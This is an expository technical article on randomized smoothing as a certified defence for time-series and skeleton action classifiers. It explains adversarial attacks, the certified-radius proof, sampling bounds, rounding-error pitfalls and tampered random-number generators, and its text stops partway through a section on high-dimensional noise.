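# Randomized smoothing as a defence for time-series and skeleton classifiers

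## Sequence and skeleton classifiers and how they are attacked

Randomized smoothing defends a classifier against deliberate tampering with its inputs. It runs the classifier on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer, which makes it possible to prove that no sufficiently small change to the input can alter that answer. Most of the research concerns images, but researchers have also applied the method to time series, such as heart monitor readings, and to human actions recorded as moving skeletons by a camera or motion-capture system. Classifiers for such data are used in healthcare, elderly care and video surveillance, where someone may profit from a wrong answer.

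### Time series and skeletons as numbers

A time series is a list of readings in time order. A classifier takes a series of d readings as a vector x = (x₁, …, x_d) and assigns it to one of a fixed number of classes. In the CricketX dataset, the twelve classes are a cricket umpire's hand signals. *Diffeomorphic Transformations for Time Series Analysis* (2023) lists the dataset with 300 readings per series.

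CricketX belongs to the UCR archive, the public collection on which researchers usually test time-series classifiers. The archive began in 2002 with 16 datasets and had 128 by 2018, according to *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018). Each dataset has a fixed division into training and test series, so that groups can compare results exactly. Many datasets are small; Beef, for example, has 30 training series and 30 test series. Researchers who report on only some of the datasets can pick those that favour their method. To demonstrate this, Dau and colleagues discarded the first quarter of every series and still beat a standard method on twenty chosen datasets. The same approach clearly beat the standard method on only 19 of the 85 datasets then in the archive. Larger collections now exist, including MONSTER, which *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning*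 (2026) describes as a complement to UCR for large-scale tests.

Most UCR series come z-normalised, with the mean of each series subtracted and the result divided by its standard deviation. This makes the sizes of changes comparable across datasets, because adding 0.1 to a reading shifts it by a tenth of the series' standard deviation, whatever the sensor measured.

A skeleton recording is a multichannel time series with three coordinates for every joint in each frame. The Kinect v2 depth camera used for the NTU RGB+D datasets tracks 25 joints, so 60 frames of one person give 60 × 25 × 3 = 4,500 numbers. A two-person action such as hugging takes twice as many. Recordings differ in length, so researchers sample a fixed number of frames from each or pad the short ones with zeros.

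Three skeleton datasets recur in the literature. *NTU RGB+D* (Shahroudy, Liu and colleagues, 2016) introduced the first version of the NTU data, now usually called NTU60, which includes everyday actions such as drinking, health-related actions such as falling, and two-person actions such as kicking. *NTU RGB+D 120* (Liu, Shahroudy and colleagues, 2019) doubled the number of classes. HDM05, described in *Documentation Mocap Database HDM05* (Müller, Röder and colleagues, 2007), is smaller and much cleaner because twelve cameras tracked reflective markers on the actors at 120 frames a second.

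| Dataset | Clips | Classes | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTU60 | 56,880 | 60 | 40 |
| NTU120 | 114,480 | 120 | 106 |
| HDM05 | 1,457 | about 100 | 5 |

The HDM05 figures vary between papers. Wang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Robustness of Skeleton-based Action Recognition under Adversarial Attack*, count 2,337 sequences of 130 actions, which they merge into about 60 broader classes. NTU60 has two standard tests. The cross-subject test uses 20 people for training and the other 20 for testing. The cross-view test trains on footage from two of the three cameras and tests on footage from the third.

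Several kinds of neural network classify such data. A convolutional network slides short filters along the time axis and combines the local patterns they match. A recurrent network processes the frames in order and updates an internal state at each one. A graph network treats joints as nodes and bones as links, and passes information between linked joints. All of them produce one score per class and predict the class with the highest score.

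### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong, although a person would still put it in its original class. Given a classifier f and an input x of class y, the attacker looks for a change δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y and the size of δ is at most ε. In a targeted attack, the wrong class must be one the attacker chose beforehand.

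The size of a perturbation is usually measured by its ℓ∞ or ℓ2 distance. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any one coordinate, and the ℓ2 distance is the square root of the summed squared changes. If every coordinate in a skeleton sequence with 4,500 coordinates moves by 0.01, the ℓ∞ distance is 0.01 but the ℓ2 distance is 0.67.

The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), and *GENADA* (2026) still lists it among the usual baselines for attacks on time series. It relies on the loss L, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, and on the gradient of the loss, which gives the effect of a small change to each reading. One step of the ℓ∞ version is

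x_new = Proj( x_old + α · sign(∇L) )

where α is the step size and Proj pulls any reading that has moved by more than ε back to the limit.

A toy classifier computes s = x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 2x₄ and outputs A if s is positive and B otherwise. For the series (1, 1, −1, −1), s = 0.5, so the output is A. The attack has a perturbation budget of 0.1 and a step size of 0.06.

1. The attacker wants s to fall. The signs in the formula show how: lower the first and third readings, raise the second and fourth.
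2. A step of 0.06 gives (0.94, 1.06, −1.06, −0.94). Now s = 0.17 and the answer is still A.
3. Another step would bring each change to 0.12, which is over budget, and the projection cuts it back to 0.1. The series is now (0.9, 1.1, −1.1, −0.9), s = −0.05, and the answer is B.

There are sixteen ways to add or subtract 0.1 at each of four readings, and only this one changes the answer, so random noise of the same size would usually leave it unchanged. The difference between deliberate and random changes grows with the number of coordinates, because the effects of deliberate changes add up while those of random changes largely cancel. In a real network the gradient also changes from point to point, so the attacker recomputes it at every step, often hundreds of times.

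Early experiments found time-series classifiers easy to fool. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (2019) tested attacks on a ResNet-type convolutional network across 85 UCR datasets. According to *Deep learning for time series classification* (2020), a one-step gradient attack cut the network's accuracy by 43.2% on average, and an iterative attack related to PGD cut it by 56.89%. Short series, such as those in ItalyPowerDemand with 24 readings each, were more resistant. This fits the arithmetic above, because with fewer coordinates there are fewer small changes to add up.

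The weakness also appears in equipment now in use. CERN uses a convolutional network to help align the crystals that steer stray particles out of the Large Hadron Collider's beam. The concern there is sensor noise rather than sabotage, and PGD is used to search for the worst case. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) reports a clean accuracy of 93.9% on 296 test windows. Accuracy fell to 79.4% when PGD could move each reading by up to 0.12 of its channel's standard deviation, and to 39.2% when that limit was doubled.

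### What the attacker knows and can reach

PGD needs the gradient, and computing the gradient requires the model's parameters. An attack that uses the parameters is called a white-box attack. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Towards Understanding the Adversarial Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Action Recognition* that it is cautious to assume the attacker has the parameters, because a defender never knows how much an attacker has found out, and an attacker who owns the same device may be able to extract the model from it.

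A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be just the predicted class. Finding the boundary between two classes by trial and error then takes many queries, which a commercial service may limit. One way around this is a transfer attack, in which the attacker runs a white-box attack on a different model, called the surrogate. The attacker then submits the result to the target, hoping that both models make the same mistake.

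It is hard to predict whether adversarial examples computed on one model will fool another. Wang and colleagues computed altered motions on one graph network, 2s-AGCN, and tried them on other networks. The motions fooled DGNN in 98.4% of cases and MSG3D in 3.1%. Zheng and colleagues got only about a quarter of their examples to transfer between two separately trained copies of the same convolutional network. A model may therefore withstand a transfer attack only because the attacker computed the examples on an unsuitable surrogate model.

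*Bones of Contention* (Cao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical system in which a local device extracts the skeleton and a cloud server classifies it. An attacker who intercepts the data at the server can replace the coordinates at will, for example to hide an emergency or a crime. The attacker's other option is to move differently in front of the camera. Zheng and colleagues imagine a person who kicks somebody and wants the system to register "drinking water".

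The second route looks much harder for the small changes that PGD produces, since the actor would have to hold deviations of a few degrees at many joints, frame after frame. A person could plausibly perform the larger change that Cao and colleagues tested. They replaced the lower-body posture during an upper-body action such as drinking, and the predictions of existing models tended to change. This attack requires no access to the model, not even queries.

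### What is special about motion

An attacker cannot move a skeleton's joints as independently as the pixels of a photograph, because the bones between them keep their length. An NTU skeleton has 25 joints connected by 24 bones. Moving a wrist one centimetre along a 25-centimetre forearm changes the forearm's length by 4%. Zheng and colleagues let an attack change bone lengths by 1% to 3%, and only because the NTU measurements themselves contain errors. They also limit the change in joint angles to roughly 6 to 12 degrees and the change in a joint's speed to about 10%.

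The limit on speed matters because neighbouring frames resemble each other. Suppose an attack shifts a hand one centimetre forward in one frame and one centimetre back in the next, alternating at 30 frames a second. These small shifts add an acceleration of 36 metres per second squared, more than three times that of gravity, and an observer sees the hand tremble.

Changes to a skeleton are also hard to hide because one frame has only 75 coordinates, while an image has many thousands of pixel values. Wang and colleagues concluded that the size of a change is a poor guide to whether people notice it. In their tests, the SMART attack preserved the original motion's bone lengths and accelerations. Participants found the resulting motions more natural than those from an attack that only kept the displacement small, even though SMART generally moved the joints further.

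Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition*, argue that closeness to the original is the wrong test. Natural motions are sparse among all possible sequences of coordinates, so most near neighbours of a real motion are not motions a body could make. The researchers instead check whether the altered motion's bones vary in length, whether its feet slide along the ground, and how smoothly its joints move.

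Because of these constraints, most changes within the radius that a defence guarantees are physically impossible, so much of the guarantee covers attacks that a careful attacker would never use. A smooth, natural-looking change can also be large enough to fall outside the radius.

### Empirical and certified defences

The best-known empirical defence is adversarial training, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) sets out as a problem with two nested parts:

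min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner part looks for the most harmful change to each training input, usually with PGD. The outer part adjusts the model's parameters θ to classify the altered inputs correctly. Training alternates between the two and is slow because every step includes an attack. Fink and colleagues fine-tuned the trained CERN network this way, raising robust accuracy from 79.4% to 86.2% at the smaller of the two budgets above and from 39.2% to 57.8% at the larger. Clean accuracy also rose slightly, to 94.3%, perhaps because the altered inputs enlarged a small training set.

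None of these figures rules out a better attack. PGD follows the gradient from one point to the next and does not check every permitted change, so it can miss adversarial examples. Fink and colleagues ran two software libraries' versions of PGD, with the same settings, on the same original network and measured robust accuracies of 79.4% and 83.8%. Robust accuracy measured this way is therefore an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest possible attack, and a defence that merely obstructs PGD can look strong. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* that later attackers bypassed defences that worked by disrupting the gradient.

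A careless test can also underestimate robustness. When Fink and colleagues let PGD alter the data after normalisation without enforcing the rules of that step, the software gave a robust accuracy of 9.5%. Most of the supposed adversarial examples could not occur in the real system or did not fool it, and checking them against the full pipeline raised the figure to 76.7%.

A certified defence replaces the search for adversarial examples with a proof. For a given input x, it provides a radius r such that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance r. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on accuracy under the best possible attack of a given size, and robust accuracy is an upper bound. Exact proofs for neural networks are computationally very hard in general, and Zheng and colleagues chose randomized smoothing partly because it scales to complicated skeleton models. The proof holds only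 for the stated distance. For example, someone who crouches while drinking moves many joints by tens of centimetres, which a certificate for small changes does not cover.

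## How Gaussian noise yields a certified radius

Randomized smoothing starts from a base classifier f, which can be any ordinary classifier, and builds a second classifier g on top of it. This smoothed classifier returns the class that f is most likely to give for a noisy copy of the input:

g(x) = the class c that maximises P( f(x + ε) = c ), with ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The notation N(0, σ²I) means that each coordinate gets an independent random number from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The defender chooses the noise level σ in advance and uses it for all inputs.

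The noisy copies of x form a cloud around it. If an attacker moves x slightly, the cloud moves with it but still overlaps most of its old position. The base classifier then receives much the same inputs as before, so the share of copies it assigns to each class cannot change by much.

The toy classifier in the previous section answers A when s = x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 2x₄ is positive, and s is 0.5 for the series (1, 1, −1, −1). Adding noise with σ = 0.1 to each reading changes s by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √(1² + 2² + 0.5² + 2²) = 0.304. Since s stays positive for 95% of noisy copies, g also answers A.

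### The radius formula

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved what became the standard guarantee. Let pA be the probability that f gives the most likely class, A, for a noisy copy of x, and let pB be the probability of the runner-up. Then g(x + δ) = A for every change δ whose ℓ2 length is below

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

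Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.95) ≈ 1.645. The theorem still holds if the defender has only a lower bound on pA and an upper bound on pB.

Since all the probabilities add up to 1, pB is at most 1 − pA. Putting this into the formula gives the simpler version that most researchers use:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA)

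For the toy classifier, R = 0.1 × 1.645 = 0.164. The simpler formula can certify a much smaller radius than the full one when f spreads its other answers over several classes. With pA = 0.7 and pB = 0.1, the full formula gives 0.90σ and the simpler one gives 0.52σ. Cohen and colleagues observed that the remaining answers usually go to a single runner-up, in which case the difference is small.

The theorem places almost no conditions on f, which can have any architecture and may even answer at random. However, *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) points out that each answer must be independent of earlier inputs and answers. A program that answers 0 for its first million calls and 1 from then on, which is the paper's example, violates this condition. So would a recurrent network that carried its internal state over from one noisy copy to the next.

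### Why the formula is true

Let δ be a fixed change to the input x. Let X be a noisy copy of x, and let Y be a noisy copy of x + δ. Their densities, μ_X and μ_Y, differ only in where they are centred. All the defender knows about the base classifier f is that f(X) = A with probability pA. The task is therefore to find, among all base classifiers with that probability, the one that returns A least often for Y.

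In the worst case, the region where f returns A has probability pA under X and as little probability as possible under Y. Points with the lowest ratio μ_Y/μ_X add the least probability under Y for each unit of probability under X. Adding points in increasing order of this ratio until the region's probability under X reaches pA therefore gives a region S that contains every point with a ratio of at most some threshold t.

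No other choice does better. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 for statistical tests. Let h(z) be the probability that some rival base classifier answers A at the point z. Then

P(f(Y) = A) − P(Y in S) = ∫ outside S of h·μ_Y − ∫ inside S of (1 − h)·μ_Y

μ_Y is greater than t·μ_X outside S and at most t·μ_X inside it, so replacing μ_Y with t·μ_X can only lower the right-hand side. The result is t · [P(f(X) = A) − P(X in S)]. This cannot be negative, because the rival outputs A for X with probability at least pA, and P(X in S) = pA. The original right-hand side therefore cannot be negative either, so the rival outputs A for Y at least as often as the designer's choice does.

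For two Gaussians with the same spread, the ratio is

μ_Y(z)/μ_X(z) = exp( δ·z/σ² + constant )

The likelihood ratio at z depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The region S is therefore a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For S to have probability pA under X, the boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x.

The attack moves the centre of the cloud a distance ‖δ‖ straight towards that boundary. What remains is a one-dimensional calculation:

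P(f(Y) = A) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ )

The right-hand side stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA), the radius given by the simple formula. With pA = 0.95 and σ = 0.1, a change of length 0.1 leaves A with at least 74% of the answers, and a change of length 0.164 can reduce that share to 50%. By the same argument, the runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). Setting the two bounds equal and solving for ‖δ‖ gives R, the radius in the full formula.

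### How tight the bound is

The worst case in the proof is a valid base classifier, so for any perturbation longer than R, g's prediction changes for some f with exactly the given pA and pB. Nobody can therefore prove a larger radius from these two probabilities alone.

The toy classifier is such a case because its boundary, s = 0, is flat. The distance from the series to that boundary is 0.5/3.04 = 0.164, exactly the R from the formula. The PGD attack in the previous section moved all four readings by 0.1, an ℓ2 distance of 0.2, which is outside the radius. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing a two-class linear classifier never changes its answers, so here smoothing certifies robustness that the base classifier already had.

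When the decision boundary of f is curved or in separate pieces, the formula can give a radius far smaller than the true one. Suppose f takes a single number and outputs B between −0.61 and 0.61 and A everywhere else, and σ = 1. At x = 0, the noisy input falls outside this interval 54% of the time, so g outputs A. At every other x it falls outside even more often, so g outputs A everywhere and no attack can change its output. The formula still certifies a radius of only 0.1 at x = 0.

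A defender can certify a larger radius by collecting more information about f. In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also measure how often f gives the right class under a second noise distribution, for instance one limited to points within a set distance of x. This rules out some of the worst cases that pA alone would allow. On three image datasets, the method consistently certified larger radii than the standard one with the usual 100,000 samples. In a two-class problem, a second distribution that covered exactly the region where f returns A would give the true radius, but finding that region for a neural network is very hard.

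### Two earlier proofs

Weaker guarantees came first, and Cohen and colleagues rederive two of them for comparison. Lecuyer and colleagues, who proposed the method as a provable defence, took their proof from differential privacy. That field studies how to add noise to published statistics so that no single person's record has much effect on them. Its standard result for Gaussian noise is an inequality of the form

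P(f(X) = A) ≤ e^β · P(f(Y) = A) + γ

where γ = 1.25 · exp(−σ²β²/(2‖δ‖²)). The same inequality with X and Y exchanged limits how much the runner-up can gain. Together they show that A stays ahead if pA > e^(2β)·pB + γ(1 + e^β). Solving for the length of δ gives

R = max over β of σβ / √( 2 ln[ 1.25(1 + e^β) / (pA − e^(2β)·pB) ] )

where β may be at most 1 and at most half of ln(pA/pB). For pA = 0.95 and pB = 0.05, this comes to 0.49σ, less than a third of the 1.645σ from the later formula. Because of the limit on β, it can never exceed 0.57σ, even if f gives the same answer for every noisy copy.

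Bai Li and colleagues obtained a larger radius in 2018 with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how much two probability distributions differ. For the clouds around x and x + δ, the divergence of order a is a‖δ‖²/(2σ²), and running both clouds through f cannot increase it. They calculated how large the divergence between the two sets of answers must be before the most common class can change, so any δ too short to produce that much divergence is harmless. The resulting radius is moderately smaller than the one from the half-space argument, which identifies the worst base classifier and calculates with it directly. Both older proofs rely on general inequalities that are not exact for that classifier.

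### From votes to a certificate

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it by running f on random noisy copies of the input and counting how often it outputs each class. Cohen and colleagues give one procedure for prediction and another for certification, each with an error probability α that the defender chooses.

Prediction compares the vote counts of the two leading classes. If the two were equally likely, each vote between them would be like a fair coin toss. The procedure returns the leader only if fair coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven with probability at most α, and otherwise abstains. The probability of returning a class other than g(x) is then at most α. For example, if 100 votes fall on the two classes and α = 0.001, the leader needs at least 67.

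Certification takes four steps:

1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies, typically 100, and choose the most common class as the candidate A.
2. Run f on n fresh noisy copies, typically 100,000, and count the votes for A.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on pA that is too high with probability at most α.
4. If the bound is above one half, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

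The second sample has to be fresh because the candidate may have won the first partly by luck, and reusing those votes would make pA look too high. Choosing a class other than the most likely one in the first step does little harm. Such a class has a probability of at most one half, so the procedure will almost always abstain in the fourth step.

The lower bound in the third step is usually the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the value of pA at which a vote count at least as high as the observed one has probability α. Suppose the toy classifier gives 950 votes out of 1,000 for A, with σ = 0.1 and α = 0.001. If pA were 0.925, 950 or more votes would occur about once in a thousand attempts. The bound is therefore 0.925, and the certified radius is 0.1 × Φ⁻¹(0.925) = 0.144. This is smaller than the toy classifier's true radius of 0.164 because only 1,000 votes were used.

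The certification procedure abstains unless a class gets about 550 of 1,000 votes. With few noisy copies, even a unanimous vote may not be enough, since nine votes out of nine give a lower bound on pA of 0.46 and ten out of ten give 0.501. The procedure can also abstain where the full theorem would allow a certificate. If class A has a probability of 0.45 and no other class has more than 0.1, the full formula gives a radius of 0.58σ, but the procedure's simpler formula needs pA to exceed one half.

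Abstention is uncommon on ordinary inputs. On ImageNet photographs with σ = 0.25, the prediction procedure abstained for 12% of images with 100 votes, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make abstention much more common, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. A change slightly shorter than R may leave A with just over half the probability, so that g still returns A but a limited number of votes cannot confirm it. In a fall detector, an abstention that nobody follows up could be as useful to the attacker as a wrong answer. The defender can guard against this by certifying a smaller radius, such as R − 0.25σ. By the inequality in the proof, A keeps at least 60% of the probability for all changes shorter than that.

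### The ceiling set by the number of votes

If f gives the same answer for every possible noisy copy, the true radius is infinite. The defender sees only n unanimous votes, however, and a classifier with pA slightly below 1 could have produced them too. A probability p yields n unanimous votes with probability pⁿ, so the lower bound is the value for which pⁿ = α, or p = α^(1/n). This puts a hard limit on the radius:

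| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on pA (α = 0.001) | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |

With σ = 0.1 and 1,000 votes, no input can receive a radius above 0.246. Ten times as many votes raise the limit only to 0.32. A graph of certified accuracy against radius drops abruptly to zero at this limit. The drop results from the sampling and does not mean attacks start to succeed there.

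Part of the limit comes from the Clopper–Pearson bound. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, notes that n votes have only n + 1 possible counts, so a fixed rule cannot have an error probability of exactly α for every pA. When pA is above α^(1/n), the bound never exceeds pA, so the allowed error goes unused. Voráček therefore draws a random number W between 0 and 1 and uses it to interpolate between neighbouring bounds. For 1,000 unanimous votes and W = 0.5, this raises the largest radius from 2.46σ to 2.50σ.

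Voráček proves that no valid interval for this problem is tighter. However, the radius now depends partly on the draw of W. W falls below α in about one run in a thousand, and unanimous votes then give a lower bound of 1 and an infinite radius. This is consistent with an error probability of 0.001, but redrawing W until the result looks good would void the guarantee.

The same paper addresses the need to fix the number of votes in advance. A defender who has planned 100,000 votes may see after ten that the input will not reach the desired radius. If 100,000 prove too few, adding more and testing again would exceed the error allowance. A confidence sequence solves both problems by giving bounds that are all valid at once, however long the sampling goes on. In one version, the defender updates the bound only when the number of votes reaches 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and allows the k-th update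 an error probability of α/(k(k + 1)). These allowances add up to α, so the defender may stop at any point.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate applies to a single input. If one heart recording has a certified radius of 0.144, the procedure may still return a smaller radius for the next recording, or abstain. The defender also has to compute the certificate from the untampered input, because if an attacker has already changed the recording, the procedure certifies a neighbourhood of the changed version.

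The radius is an ℓ2 distance, measured in the units in which the defender added the noise. Within a radius of 0.144, an attacker can change a single reading by up to 0.144, or all 300 readings of a CricketX series by up to 0.0083 each. Noise other than Gaussian can certify other kinds of change, such as edits to a sequence. The units matter because many programs rescale their data. Cohen and colleagues added noise to the original pixel values and standardised the images afterwards, so their radii refer to the original images. If the defender adds noise to a z-normalised series, the radius is in standard deviations, and the defender must convert it before comparing it with a sensor's error.

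Only the smoothed classifier g has the guarantee. The base classifier may fail under a much smaller change, and the certificate does not apply when an operator runs it once without noise to save time. Even a system that takes a vote over noisy copies of the input only approximates g, because g is defined by exact probabilities and the system uses a finite number of votes.

The error probability α means that if the defender certified the same input many times with new noise, at most a fraction α of the runs would return a false certificate. This limit applies to each input separately, so a test on 1,000 inputs with α = 0.001 may contain one false certificate on average. Cohen and colleagues give a formula that corrects certified accuracy for these errors. With α = 0.001 and the same error probability for the correction, the formula subtracts about one percentage point for their 500 ImageNet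 images. It subtracts about ten points for a dataset as small as Beef, which has 30 test series, although it is very conservative for so few inputs.

A certificate shows that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. If f labels nearly every noisy copy of a fall as "sitting down", g will label the fall "sitting down" too, with a large certified radius. Certified accuracy therefore counts an input only if the answer is also right, which a defender can check only on labelled test data.

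### Rounding errors

The proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers round numbers to a limited number of digits. Voráček and Hein built a base classifier that exploits this. It takes a number x, subtracts a = 210/255, adds a back, and answers 1 if the result is exactly x and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic the answer would always be 1. On a computer it depends on the last digits of x, which differ according to the input the noise was added to. The answer is 1 for practically all noisy copies of a, but for only 46% of noisy copies of 0.

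With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 votes, the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.9 around a. But the smoothed classifier gives the other answer at the point 0, which is only 0.82 away. The proof relies on the overlap between the clouds of noisy copies around two nearby inputs, and rounding can remove nearly all of that overlap when the inputs have many coordinates. Voráček and Hein estimate that for a typical small image, they can find a second image that differs by at most 2/255 at every pixel value, yet a noisy copy of the first has only about a two in ten million chance of also being a possible noisy copy of the second.

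The trick also works on 1,000 test images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The resulting classifier has a certified accuracy of 100% at a radius of 3, yet every image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest vendor could use such a classifier on a test set known in advance and an ordinary network on everything else. The problem seems to be minor for ordinary networks, since certified accuracies from the standard procedure and a corrected one differed by at most about one percentage point on CIFAR-10.

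The correction rounds the noisy input before it reaches the base classifier f, so f receives only values from a fixed grid. The program draws these rounded values directly, using random integers and probabilities precomputed to very high precision, so no uncontrolled rounding error reaches f. Certification takes 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.82 if the program reuses one set of noise for all images, and 31.7 seconds if it draws new noise for each image.

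The fast version needs inputs that lie on a grid, as pixel values do but sensor readings and joint coordinates generally do not. For these, Voráček and Hein suggest rounding the input, certifying the rounded version, and subtracting the distance between the original and rounded inputs from the radius. For a series of 300 readings and a grid spacing of 0.001, that distance is at most 0.0087, so a radius of 0.144 would shrink to no less than 0.135. A spacing of 0.0001 makes the loss negligible.

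Rounding can also affect the calculation of the radius. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, looked for adversarial examples just inside the computed radius by trying many neighbouring floating-point numbers in the direction of the class boundary. Against random linear classifiers, whose radius has a simple exact formula, they found one in about half of cases. When they required the true length of the change, not just the computed length, to be within the radius, the rate fell to about 5%. Many of these violations are tiny, some in the thirteenth decimal place.

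They also report success rates of up to 21.11% against randomized smoothing on handwritten digits. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this and raise two objections. The attack appears to count as successful whenever a simple majority of votes goes to the wrong class, but near the edge of the radius the vote may be almost evenly split, so a wrong majority can occur by chance. The attack also tries many candidates in turn, which makes a chance success more likely. Both objections are strong, so the 21.11% is not a reliable estimate of how often smoothing certificates are false.

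Jin and colleagues propose repairing the radius calculation with interval arithmetic. The program replaces every number with lower and upper limits that enclose the true value, carries both through the calculation, and reports the lower limit of the radius. This reduced the success rate of their attack on random linear classifiers to zero. It does not help with the last-digit trick above, where the fault is in the noisy copies that f receives, so a careful implementation needs both repairs.

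### Tampered random numbers

The noise comes from a random-number generator, usually part of a software library the defender did not write. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, examined what an attacker could do by altering only this generator. They modified the default generator of NumPy, a widely used Python numerical library, and certified 500 CIFAR-10 images, each with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 votes.

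Their most effective change alters one bit in every 64, which sets the sign of a noise value. If the attacker makes all the noise positive, the noisy copies fall in only one corner of the space around the input and may not include any that f would misclassify. Among images that kept their predicted class, 28% received a radius more than 1.5 times the correct one. In the worst case, the radius was 81 times the correct one. That image must have had almost no robustness to begin with, because 10,000 votes cannot certify a radius above 3.20σ = 0.80, which puts its correct radius at about 0.01 or less.

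An attacker can exploit such an error. Dahiya and colleagues cite ImageNet tests by Cohen and colleagues in which attacks found adversarial examples for 17% of images when perturbations could reach 1.5 times the correct radius, and for 53% when they could reach twice the correct radius.

The tampering hardly affects the classifier's accuracy. Dahiya and colleagues report that the random-number test suite from NIST, the US standards institute, also fails to detect it with default settings, and they call for new guidelines. Those tests check the raw bits for patterns, whereas smoothing depends on the distribution of the noise. A defender can check that distribution directly. Noise that is always positive averages about 0.8σ instead of zero, which a few dozen values would reveal. A milder version that flips the sign only occasionally is harder to detect, and it still inflated one radius 18-fold.

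With the grid method of Voráček and Hein, a defender doesn't need to trust a library's routine for Gaussian noise. The method still assumes fair random bits, so the defender must secure the generator that supplies them.

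## Why smoothing costs accuracy and computing time

The certified radius is R = σΦ⁻¹(pA), so doubling the noise level σ doubles the radius if the base classifier still gives the right answer for the same share pA of noisy copies. In practice the share falls, because noise hides the details that distinguish the classes. If a classifier is right for 95% of copies, the radius is 1.645σ. If doubling the noise lowers the share to 79%, the radius shrinks slightly, to about 1.61 times the original σ.

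### Noise level and accuracy on photographs

Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off in 2019 on 500 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. They trained a separate network for each noise level and ran each one on 100,000 noisy copies of every photograph.

| Noise level | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 0.5 | at 1.0 | at 2.0 | at 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
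| σ = 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

With pixel values from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to change 1,000 pixels by 8 of the usual 255 brightness levels. The zeros appear because 100,000 votes, even if unanimous, certify a distance of at most 3.81σ, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.9 for σ = 0.5. Any certified protection at a distance of 2 therefore requires the noisiest of the three classifiers, which has a clean accuracy of 44% instead of 67%.

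Later systems lose much less accuracy. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) report a clean accuracy of 79% and a certified accuracy of 74% at distance 0.5, 64% at 1.0 and 29% at 3.0. The 2019 figure at distance 3.0 was 12%. They tested only 100 photographs, so the 74% has a sampling error of about plus or minus nine points, but the gain over the 49% reported in 2019 is too large to be chance. Much of the gain comes from bigger models. A network with 552 million parameters removes noise from each copy, then a second network with 87 million classifies it.

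### Changes to every coordinate

The Gaussian certificate is for ℓ2 distance, but many attacks are bounded in ℓ∞ distance, which means they can change each coordinate by up to ε. Over d coordinates, such a change can reach an ℓ2 distance of ε√d, so a radius of R only guarantees protection against ℓ∞ changes up to R/√d. In February 2020, three groups studied whether another kind of noise could avoid this loss, and their results were largely negative.

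Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, considered noise drawn independently for each coordinate. Their proof uses a base classifier that adds up all d coordinates and outputs A if the total is below a threshold. Noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate gives the total a standard deviation of only σ√d, because positive and negative values largely cancel. An attacker who raises every coordinate by ε raises the total by the full εd. If the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations above the clean total, the attacker needs εd = 1.645σ√d, or ε = 1.645σ/√d, to reach it.

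The shape of the noise hardly matters, since a sum of many independent random numbers is close to normally distributed in any case. For any symmetric, continuous noise of this kind, Kumar and colleagues prove that the certifiable ℓ∞ radius is at most

σ/(2√2·√d) · ( 1/√(1 − pA) + 1/√pB )

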